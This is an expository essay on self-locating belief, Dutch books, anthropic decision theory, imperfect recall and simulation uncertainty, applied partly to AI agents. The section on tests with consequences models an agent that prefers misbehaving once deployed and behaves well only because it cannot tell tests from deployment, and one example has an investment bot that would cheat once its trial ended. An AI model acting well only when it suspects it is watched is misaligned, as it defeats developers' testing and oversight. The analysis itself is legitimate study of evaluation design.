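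Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that the correct answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on which of these theories is right. The argument uses Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In one that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004, the bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another every time she wakes. The figures below use his bets, with $1 or $2 added to each outcome as a sweetener.

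| Bet | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Each awakening | +$11 | −$9, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of 1/2, so the first bet has an expected gain of $1.50. What happens next depends on Beauty's beliefs and her decision theory:

- A causal halfer sees an even chance of winning $11 or losing $9 on the present bet. She accepts, and loses $2 overall however the coin lands.
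- A causal thirder gives tails 2/3, expects to lose $2.33, and declines.
- An evidential halfer gives tails 1/2 but reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts at the other awakening. Tails would then cost her $18, so she expects to lose $3.50 and declines.

An evidential thirder would decline this bet too, but she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in the stakes. Briggs argues that other bets can guarantee her a loss. Suppose the Sunday bet pays $26 on heads and costs $24 on tails, and the bet at each awakening costs $30 on heads and pays $10 on tails. Counting $20 on tails for the two awakenings, she values the second bet at −30/3 + 20 × 2/3, or $3.33, so she accepts it and loses $4 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

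The difference is easiest to see in the odds at which each agent is willing to bet on tails.

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Halfer | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

On Sunday, Beauty would want her later selves to bet at odds of 2 to 1 in favor of tails, because she will make each bet twice if the coin lands tails. Briggs shows that anyone who bets at these odds is safe from Dutch books. Thirders who use causal decision theory and halfers who use evidential decision theory both bet at these odds, although they assign different probabilities to heads.

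The halfers here are double halfers. Draper and Pust found a simpler set of bets that guarantees a loss for a single halfer, who gives heads 2/3 once she knows it is Monday. On Sunday she pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. On Monday, after the bookmaker tells her the day, she pays 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. The two tickets cost her $1.15 and return $1 whichever way the coin lands.

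A Dutch book shows something about an agent's beliefs only if she knows how the bets work. Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirders, with a Sunday bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails, and a later bet that costs $20 on heads and pays $10 on tails. If the bookmaker makes the second offer only on Monday, Beauty can infer the day from the offer, and she declines. If he makes it at every awakening, she nets $5 on tails. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids the problem by taking the same drug and sleeping on the same schedule as Beauty. An instance of a program should likewise consider which runs receive an offer, since an offer that reaches only some of them is evidence about which run it is.

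### Why a consistent agent can still miss the best policy

An agent can avoid sure losses and still follow a poor policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied how both safe pairs perform in general. Tewolde and colleagues explain that an agent using either pair finds no reason to change its action if it already follows the ex ante optimal policy, but it may also find no reason to leave a much worse one.

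Suppose an operator asks a program the same question twice and wipes its memory in between. The program earns $3 if it answers A both times, $1 if it answers B both times, and nothing if the answers differ. A causal thirder whose policy is B expects its other answer to be B, so it expects to earn nothing by switching to A. It stays with B and earns $1. An evidential halfer reasons that if it answers A once, it will answer A both times, so it chooses A and earns $3.

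Now suppose the first question appears on a red screen and the second on a blue one. The evidential halfer can also get stuck on a suboptimal policy if it treats its choice on the red screen as no evidence about its choice on the blue one. A designer who compares whole policies picks A for both screens. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) states the general pattern: every optimal policy is stable for the evidential agent, and every policy stable for the evidential agent is stable for the causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse.

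The evidential agent could try to escape by treating the two screens as similar enough for one choice to be evidence about the other. However, *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that agents who reason this way can face a sure loss in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, whether they are halfers or thirders. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, the causal thirder gets the best expected total in games where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. The payoffs in the A-or-B game don't add up this way, because the value of one answer depends on the other.

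Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the pairing from forgetful agents to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box behind. An agent who follows causal decision theory normally takes both boxes. But if she thinks she may be a simulation run by the predictor, leaving the second box could cause the predictor to fill the first.

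### Anthropic decision theory

Causal thirders and evidential halfers place the same bets, so we can't infer an agent's credences from its bets alone. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this as a reason to leave out self-locating credences. Frequencies don't settle them either, because a forecaster can count how often she is right per awakening or per experiment. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only what both sides accept: the ordinary chances, what the agent values, the fact that the copies are identical, and standard decision theory for everything else.

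Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? On Sunday she can work out which price limit she wants her later selves to use. If she adds up their gains, a price of x gives an expected result of

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she averages their gains, it is

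½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

and she should pay at most 50 pence. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but they can agree on every fact about the experiment. They differ in what they value.

Armstrong assumes that Beauty can bind her later selves to a plan as long as they remember it and share her preferences. Copies that a machine created from scratch have no Sunday self to make a plan, so he adds the principle that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, payoffs and chances are the same.

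The averaging version behaves much like SSA with its reference class. If Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including Ω people outside the experiment, the most she should pay is

2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

This value is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. Under SSA, adding outside observers to the reference class likewise moves Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 towards 1/3. A choice of whom to care about thus replaces the seemingly arbitrary choice of reference class.

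Copies that are not quite identical can't assume they will choose alike. Armstrong's solution is a "self-confirming linking". A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices two agents could make, such as "we will both decide the same way". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will decide in opposite ways" is not self-confirming for identical agents, because they would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected result using ordinary, non-anthropic probabilities.

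For example, suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make the coupon worth an extra 5 pence to that copy. Both copies want to buy at prices below 2/3 of a pound, and neither does at prices more than 5 pence above that, so at those prices they can safely believe that they will choose alike. At prices in between, a copy that likes the colour might buy, assuming that the other would too, but a copy that doesn't like it would not buy, so the belief would be false.

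Armstrong presents ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. ADT works in some cases with infinitely many observers, where SIA and SSA both break down. But it is incomplete when agents differ a lot, because there may be several ways to link their decisions that favour different agents. The agents then need a way to share the gains, which Armstrong does not supply.

### The doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher as bets

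The doomsday argument is much less alarming when recast as a decision. Suppose that 10^12 AI instances will ever run if some event X happens, and 10^9 if it doesn't. X and an unrelated event Y each have a probability of 1/2. An instance that cares about the average welfare of all instances can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. The coupon on Y has about 500 times the expected effect on the average, because it may pay when the pound is spread over only 10^9 instances, while the coupon on X pays only when there are 10^12.

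The instance chooses Y, as if it thought X was very unlikely. But Armstrong points out that the instance has no special fear of an early end, and that its choice is a quirk of caring about averages. An instance that cares about the total would be indifferent between the coupons.

The same approach works for the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose there is one such philosopher if the universe is small and a trillion trillion of them if it is large, and physics favours neither. A philosopher who wants to increase everyone's total welfare should accept a bet that wins him one pound if the universe is large and loses him a million pounds if it is small. All his counterparts will make the same bet, so a win is worth a trillion trillion pounds in total. He need not think the large universe is more likely. Armstrong argues that a selfish philosopher, who ignores his counterparts' winnings, should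 bet only at even odds.

This explains the strange bets without attributing strange beliefs to the altruist, but the bets are still somewhat strange. The altruist would bet against strong experimental evidence for the small universe because so much more is at stake in the large one. Armstrong considers this no odder than other cases where a tiny probability of an enormous benefit determines a decision, but many people find those cases troubling too.

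### Selfish copies

A critic can object that values replace beliefs only for agents that care about their copies. Suppose there are two copies, in Rooms 1 and 2, and each can pay 40 pence for a ticket that gives its buyer £1 if the buyer is in Room 1. If both buy, one gains 60 pence and the other loses 40. An agent that adds or averages its copies' gains should buy. A selfish copy cares only about its own gain, so whether it should buy seems to depend on how likely it is to be in Room 1. Scoring the policy by a selfish copy's goal requires giving each room a weight, and those weights look like self-locating probabilities.

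Armstrong replies that it is unclear what selfishness means for an agent with copies. He names the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine creates one of them, each with equal probability, and on tails it creates both. The table shows what Sleeping Beauty gets if every copy pays x for the coupon.

| Outcome | Chance | She cares only about her own body | She identifies with whichever copy exists on heads |
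|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

One kind of selfish agent behaves like a thirder and the other like a halfer. Armstrong thinks we should work out what counts as "itself" from an agent's preferences, not the other way round. He also doubts that selfishness is stable, since an agent that could change its definition of "itself" would have a motive to do so.

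This reply helps a designer, who can give a program goals that don't mention "I", such as delivering every parcel once. It is less helpful to a copy that already exists and cares what happens to it. The reply also weakens Armstrong's treatment of the presumptuous philosopher, because a philosopher who is selfish about his own body would bet like a thirder, at enormous odds, and only the other kind of selfishness leads to even odds.

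### Forgetting by design

For a long time, mainly philosophers and game theorists studied imperfect recall, while AI researchers usually assumed that a computer would remember everything. Several practical problems have since given AI researchers reasons to study it too.

Tewolde and colleagues describe an agent that recommends content on many people's phones and is out of contact with its operator for a day. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, they all show the same content and the operator learns little. The best policy is for each phone to choose at random, with suitable odds. A team whose members can't communicate has the same structure, because one can treat it as a single player who forgets at each move what it knew at the previous one.

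Other agents must delete what they learn. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People will be reluctant to share their HIV status with it unless it erases the records of everyone it finds unsuitable. Inventors who must reveal an idea to get funding have a similar problem, since the investor might steal it. One possible solution is to let an AI that forgets the idea make the funding decision. Testing is another reason to make an agent forget, since it should not know whether it has already acted in a simulation.

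Forgetting can also save computing power. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first programs to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker used simplified versions of the game in which a player forgets unimportant details of the past. This left more capacity to represent the present in detail.

In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison between copies and a forgetful agent to separate agents in symmetrical positions who all play the same way. Self-driving cars that run the same software are an example.

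More memory can leave an agent worse off when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout, because cheating during the trial would get it caught. The customer can therefore trust it with her money. If the bot can remember, it will behave well during the trial and then steal her money. She foresees this and refuses to invest, which leaves both of them worse off. An agent on its own never does worse with more memory if it plays optimally. Berker and colleagues measure the benefit of memory by dividing the best payoff with it by the best payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver, this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3.

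An opponent can also make it impossible to settle on a policy in advance. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a footballer who chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if both choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she always picks the same side, he learns to jump there. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to stick to one side. No pair of strategies is therefore stable. She could solve the problem by tossing one coin for both choices, but she would have to remember the result. An operator can give copies of a program this kind of memory by sending them all the same random number.

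### How hard it is to find the best policy

The driver's problem takes one line of algebra, but larger ones quickly become difficult. If an agent remembers everything, the time a computer needs to find its best policy grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that this holds even if the agent can't tell any of its decisions apart and no path is more than three moves long. *Imperfect-Recall Games* adds that removing all chance events doesn't make such problems easier.

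The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial in one variable with one peak. An agent that can tell a thousand situations apart has at least a thousand variables, and its payoff can have many peaks of different heights, so the highest is hard to find. It is much easier to find a policy that no small change improves, and these are exactly the policies that a causal thirder sees no reason to leave. The thirder's comparison of actions gives the slope of the payoff, as it did for the driver, so a computer can start from any policy and keep adjusting it in the direction that raises the payoff.

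The 2026 study tested this on 61 problems of three kinds: tests of agents in simulation, searches under privacy rules, and randomly generated problems. One of the searches resembles the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed. Gurobi, a commercial program, guarantees the best policy if it finishes, but it finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes, and on the other problems with more than about 20,000.

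The climbing methods handled problems with millions of points. The standard one, gradient descent, moves the policy in small steps in the direction of the slope, and someone has to choose the step size. Tewolde and colleagues also tried regret matching, which needs no step size and which earlier researchers had used mostly for two-player games such as poker. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

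A variant of regret matching achieved a payoff at least as high as every other method's on about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent, and was often many times faster. In one privacy problem with 2.2 million points, basic regret matching finished in less than two and a half hours with a payoff of 16.36, while gradient descent had reached 16.20 after four hours and was still running.

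In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, the climbing methods also found the best policy. They are not guaranteed to do so on larger problems, and Tewolde and colleagues constructed an example in which all of them stop at a policy arbitrarily far below the best. The methods also need a list of every situation that could arise, which nobody could write out for an agent that holds open-ended conversations.

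## What an agent should believe when it knows it is sometimes simulated

Developers often test a program on simulated inputs before they let it act on real ones. If the simulation is good enough, the program can't tell from its inputs whether it is being tested, but it may still know that such tests take place. Suppose an agent knows that its developers will run it 1,000 times with the same inputs and that 900 of these runs are tests. Because it knows the number of runs, under both SSA and SIA it should divide its credence equally among them and be 90% sure that the present run is a test.

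### Two questions about simulation

Philosophers have mostly discussed a different question, which is whether the whole human world is a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Humans will very probably die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, with technology far beyond ours.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own history.
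3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom's simulation argument compares the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, and each of these runs a million simulated histories with as many people in each as in a real one. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. This fraction is small only if hardly any civilisations become posthuman or those that do run very few simulations. Bostrom then adds an indifference premise: if a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no information about whether we are among them, our credence that we are should be x.

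In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to the claim that we live in a simulation but declines to give a figure. He thinks there is no strong evidence for or against any of the argument's three statements. People who accept the argument often find it obvious which statement is true, but they disagree about which one.

One objection is that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about what computers could do comes from the world around us, and if that world is a simulation, that evidence may not apply to the world outside. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third statement is true anyway, and if we are not, we can rely on the evidence. Another objection is that we might live so early that nobody has created the simulated people yet. He answers that if everyone with experiences like ours guessed this, almost all of them would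 be wrong.

The indifference premise is more controversial. Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* points out that proportions should not guide someone who has more specific information. For example, a woman who knows that about half of all humans are male should not be 50% sure that she is male. Bostrom's premise covers only people with no such information, so the question is whether we already know from ordinary experience that we are not in a simulation.

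An AI that knows it is sometimes simulated can estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation from its developers' records of how often they run them, without forecasts about posthuman civilisations. Finding out that it was in one would also change its beliefs much less than the same discovery would change a human's. As Kovarik and colleagues point out, humans who discovered that they lived in a simulation would have to change their whole view of the world, and would still wonder who was running it and what the simulators' world was like. An AI can already have a fairly complete picture of the world, including computers, developers and tests, and be unsure only whether this run is a test. If it learns that it is, it has to give up some beliefs about its immediate surroundings, such as that it is talking to a real customer, but it can keep its picture of how the world works.

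Bostrom's question of whether we live in a simulation also applies to an AI, because if its makers live in one, so does the AI. But this makes no difference to whether its developers are testing it. Kovarik and colleagues use "real world" to mean whatever domain the agent cares about, which for a trading program might be the financial markets.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) gives the best-known case of this kind of uncertainty. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise, it will torture him.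 Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies.

Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be 50% sure that he is Dup and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. The 50% figure follows from a principle of indifference, on which two positions deserve equal credence if they are in the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside.

The restriction to a single world keeps the principle from leading to general scepticism. You can still dismiss the idea that you are a brain in a vat and nothing else exists, because that would be a different world from the one you believe in. But the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats and notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he thinks some of the brains feel exactly as he does, Elga's principle implies he should take seriously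 the possibility that he is one of them.

Elga argues for the principle with a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly the same. Al knew the plan in advance. During the night, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they make the duplicate however it lands. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

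1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If Al learned that he was the original, the probability of heads would still be 10%.
3. If Al learned that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads would still be 10%.

Let a be Al's credence that he is the original. The first two claims imply that a is the same whichever way the coin landed. The two possibilities in the third claim therefore have probabilities of 0.1a and 0.9(1 − a), and the claim amounts to

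0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

which is true only if a is 1/2.

Nearly all the controversy is about the third claim. Elga supports it with a variant in which only one of the two men wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, since he knew all along that someone would wake up feeling like this, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%.

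Whoever wakes up can trust his memories of being Al as a record of what happened to Al, but they don't show that he is Al, so he can't conclude from them that the coin landed heads. Elga argues that if he could, he would be entitled to announce with relief that he had escaped the coma, even though there was a 90% chance that Al would end up in one.

### Objections to indifference

A critic can reply that the coma case assumes what Elga wants to prove. Suppose Al is inclined to be 90% sure he is the original whenever he wakes up after being copied. In the coma case, the two remaining possibilities are then equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. This may be unreasonable, but it is consistent. Waking up gives Al no evidence about the coin only if he already considers himself equally likely to be either man. The argument should therefore persuade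 only those who find the third claim plausible in its own right.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks that Al should not have a precise credence. Weatherson distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we do not. The spin of a roulette wheel is a risk, but a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. He represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%. Al has no reason to favour either identity, and he can respect this symmetry by giving both the same range.

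On this view, Al's credence in heads need not stay at 10% in the coma case, because an ordinary risk can become uncertain. Weatherson imagines a gambler, Mack, who rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. At first she gives a roll of two a probability of 1/6. When she hears that Mack has won his bet, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if the second horse won, so she becomes as uncertain about the die as she is about the race. Similarly, when Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is the original.

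In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes replies that any particular range looks arbitrary. The least arbitrary choice would be the full range from 0 to 100%. But then, on the usual interpretation, Al would not count as more confident that two plus two is four than that he is the original. Builes also argues that two people with the same evidence should not be forced to disagree. If Al and his duplicate were each 90% sure of being the original, and someone was about to torture the duplicate, each would think the other was probably in danger.

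Weatherson has two further objections. The first draws on the view, held by Timothy Williamson and others, that a person's evidence includes what he knows about the world, even if a deceived duplicate would feel exactly the same. If the real Dr Evil knows that he is on the Moon, his evidence rules out being Dup. Builes allows for this by applying his version of the principle only to positions compatible with the agent's evidence, whatever that includes. The second objection concerns infinitely many duplicates. If each is equally likely to be you, each must have a probability of zero, yet the probabilities should add up to 1. Builes suggests that one could either drop that requirement or limit the principle to finite cases.

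These objections matter less to a developer, who will never run infinitely many copies. Even if a deployed agent has better evidence than a simulated one in Williamson's sense, both run the same program on the same inputs, so the deployed agent can't use that evidence to act differently. The developer can also avoid the dispute about precise credences by running the agent only once and tossing a coin to decide whether the run is a test. The agent is then uncertain about an ordinary chance event. Even Adlam, who thinks credences about one's position within a single world merely encode practical goals, could agree that the agent should assign 50% to being in a test.

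The most recent challenge is about scepticism. Some cosmological theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist for a moment and have random experiences. If good scientific evidence supported a theory on which most observers with our evidence were Boltzmann brains, indifference would not let us accept the theory and still think we were ordinary people. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that simulations raise the same problem. They therefore consider a bias that would give each position in which one is massively deceived only a fraction of the weight of an undeceived position in the same world.

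They find that bias also has strange results. Suppose one person is in a green room on Monday. She dies that night, and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, a second person is born on Tuesday in a white room lit green, so she is deceived about its colour. On tails, the second person is born in a room that really is green. Suppose, for example, that a deceived position gets a tenth of the usual weight. If someone who knows it is Monday should give heads 50%, the first and second person have weights of 1 and 0.1 on heads, and 1 and 1 on tails. The probability of heads before considering any evidence is then 1.1/3.1, or 35%, although the coin is fair. If we instead set this probability at 50%, someone who knows it is Monday should be 65% sure that a coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. As the weight of the deceived position falls to zero, these figures approach the 1/3 and 2/3 familiar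 from Sleeping Beauty.

An agent with the same bias would give its 900 test runs a combined weight of 90 and its 100 real runs a weight of 100, so it would be 53% sure that any given run was real. It would therefore favor the wrong answer in all 900 test runs. The case for the bias is also weaker for agents than for humans, because an agent can accept that it is probably in a test without giving up its scientific beliefs.

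### Threats against copies and tests with consequences

If credence depends on the number of duplicates, Dr Evil can protect himself by making more of them. Elga points out that he could have filled his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture if they don't surrender, and Dr Evil could respond with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

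The Force's threat works only because Dr Evil cares about what happens to him even if he is Dup. Kovarik and colleagues note that it would not work on an agent that cares only about the real world. Suppose a program values launching a real missile at 1 and everything else at 0, and its enemies run 999 simulated copies of it that they will punish for launching. The program should be 99.9% sure that it is one of these copies. But its choice affects what it values only if it is real, so launching has an expected value of 0.001, compared with 0 for surrendering. Adding more copies lowers the expected value of launching, but never to zero. This is a natural case to consider because the designer of an AI will often care only about real effects and instruct the AI accordingly.

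An agent that knows it is sometimes simulated has a reason to behave well in a simulation if someone will act on the results. Tewolde and colleagues study a developer who may simulate an agent several times and deploys it only if it acts as intended every time. If the agent ever misbehaves in a simulation, the game ends and the agent gets a fixed payoff, such as zero.

For example, suppose the agent will get 3 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well, but nothing if it fails a test. It can't tell tests from deployment, so it acts well with the same probability g every time. With n tests, its expected payoff is

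gⁿ × (3 − 2g)

Without any tests, the agent does best by always acting badly. With one test, its best choice is to act well 75% of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.125. Two tests are enough to make always acting well its best policy, even though it would prefer to act badly in deployment. Repeated tests also filter out agents that do not plan in this way. An agent that acts badly 10% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty tests. Both effects depend on the agent being unable to recognise a test, and language models sometimes can recognise one.

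### Simulations within simulations

Kovarik and colleagues use simulation to help two agents cooperate when each would otherwise have a reason to betray the other. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

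Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, they both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Simulating the game once beforehand and showing the result to both agents does not help them cooperate. An agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real, because the simulated agents had nothing to watch. It also knows that its choice can no longer influence the other agent, so it defects.

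In recursive joint simulation, the simulated agents can watch simulations too:

1. Before the two agents act, a device simulates their whole situation with probability p, including the device itself. With probability 1 − p, it refuses.
2. Each simulated device does the same, so there may be many levels of simulation before one refuses.
3. The agents at the deepest level act without having watched a simulation.
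4. The agents one level up watch everything that happened below them and then act. This continues up to the real agents.
5. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, which are all that the agents at every level care about.

An agent that has watched a simulation can't conclude that it is itself real, because most simulated agents have watched one too. If it is in a simulation, the agents outside will see what it does.

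Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to one that the same agents repeat forever, which means that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of the repeated game. The real interaction corresponds to a last round, which is the only one that counts. The probability that there are exactly k levels of simulation below the real agents is

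pᵏ(1 − p)

In the infinitely repeated game, every round counts, but each counts only p times as much as the one before. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the round after k earlier ones has weight pᵏ(1 − p). A given sequence of actions therefore contributes the same amount to the expected payoff in both games.

This means that strategies from repeated games also work here. One of them is called grim trigger: cooperate if you have seen no defection in any simulation, and otherwise defect. Suppose the other agent follows this strategy and nobody has defected so far. If you cooperate and continue to follow the strategy, you get 3. If you defect, there is a probability of 1 − p that you are real and get 5. There is also a probability of p that you are in a simulation, in which case the agents above you see your defection, everyone above defects, and the real payoff is 1. Cooperating is at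 least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p

which is true when p is at least 1/2. If the device refuses only 1% of the time, p is 0.99 and defecting has an expected payoff of only 1.04. At p = 0.4 the expected payoff is 3.4, so cooperation breaks down.

This argument does not depend on disputed views about decision theory. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar agents, an evidential decision theorist might cooperate, but a causal one would defect. In recursive joint simulation, a simulated agent's choice can causally affect what the real agents do, because the real agents see that choice before they act.

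A fixed limit on the number of simulations can make the scheme fail. Suppose the device never runs more than three levels. An agent that sees three simulations knows it is real and defects. An agent that sees two knows that any agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects as well. The same reasoning applies to agents that see one or none, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Kovarik and colleagues point out that some other games allow cooperation even with a known last round, so a limited number of simulations can still be useful.

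### Unfair agreements

Recursive joint simulation can also support outcomes that favour one agent. Folk theorems for repeated games show that, if the future matters enough, agents can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Recursive joint simulation is equivalent to a repeated game, so the same holds when p is high enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so agents can sustain any feasible deal that gives both more than 1.

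For example, one agent might demand to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. If the other refuses, both defect from then on. When p is 0.99, the number is divisible by ten in about 10% of real interactions, so under this deal the exploited agent gets about 2.7 on average and the other gets 3.2. The exploited agent accepts because it would get close to 1 if it refused. Much more lopsided deals are possible, and so is mutual defection, since neither agent gains by cooperating alone.

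Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice, because people would have to agree to delegate their decisions to agents that it can simulate, and would presumably agree only if they expected to gain. This rules out deals that leave someone worse off, but someone who expects a payoff of 1 without the device might still agree to a deal worth 1.2 to her and much more to the other side.

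### What the agent should believe about its depth

An agent in this game sees how many simulations are below it, but not how many levels are above it. Suppose it sees m simulations. The total number of levels, including its own and the real one, is therefore at least m + 1. The agent is n levels below reality if the total is n + m + 1, which, given what it has seen, has a probability of

pⁿ⁺ᵐ(1 − p) / pᵐ = pⁿ(1 − p)

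The number of simulations the agent has watched should not affect its belief about whether it is real. If p is 1/2, it should be 50% sure that it is real, 25% sure that it is one level deep and 12.5% sure that it is two levels deep. If p is 0.99, it should be only 1% sure that it is real. The probability of being n levels deep is also the probability that a repeated game will continue for exactly n more rounds, so an agent that reasons from its own position compares cooperating and defecting in the same way as a player in that game.

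Thirders and double halfers agree on these figures, although they disagree about Sleeping Beauty, who can wake twice with the same evidence. Each history here contains at most one level at which an agent has seen exactly m simulations, so thirders count no history more than once.

Single halfers disagree. Suppose p is 1/2 and a single halfer has seen no simulations. If its reference class contains all the points at which it acts, it is about 72% sure that it is real, because single halfing favours histories with few levels, just as it favours the shorter game when a coin decides between one round and two.

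Whether thirders and double halfers agree depends on when the agents act. Before an agent learns how many simulations are below it, its situation is the same at every level. If the device needed the agents' consent before each simulation, they would have to choose without knowing how often they had already chosen, and thirders and double halfers would disagree as usual.

### Whether an agent could tell the difference

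All of this assumes that a simulation looks the same as reality to the agent inside it. Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections.

One objection is that it might be impossible in principle to simulate an agent without the agent being able to tell. Someone might say that simulated consciousness is not real consciousness, and that she can tell hers is real. Kovarik and colleagues have nothing new to say about whether this argument works for humans, but they don't see how it could work for AI. A computer runs the agent's program in the same way whether its inputs come from the world or from a simulation. The agent receives those inputs as a stream of bits, and a developer can in principle make the two streams identical. Even if conscious, human-level AIs could tell the difference, simpler agents can't always do so, since developers already test them without their noticing. Such an agent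 may never wonder whether it is in a test, but a developer could program it to take the possibility into account.

The other objection is that convincing simulations might be too hard to build. A capable agent could choose an experiment at random and check whether the result matched what it would expect in the real world. Kovarik and colleagues take this objection more seriously. They suggest asking which agents a developer can fool, and whether any of those agents are still capable enough for the task.

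In the clearest case, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Alice and Bob each give her a program that reads the results of earlier simulations as a list of numbers and outputs an amount to donate. Cecile runs the simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. The programs exchange no other information with the outside world, so if her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its output will determine a real donation.

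The task becomes much harder if the programs must make the payments themselves through their owners' online bank accounts. Cecile would then need convincing copies of the banks' systems and of all the information the programs could find there. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply with the amount of interaction, and to depend on how hard the agent tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.

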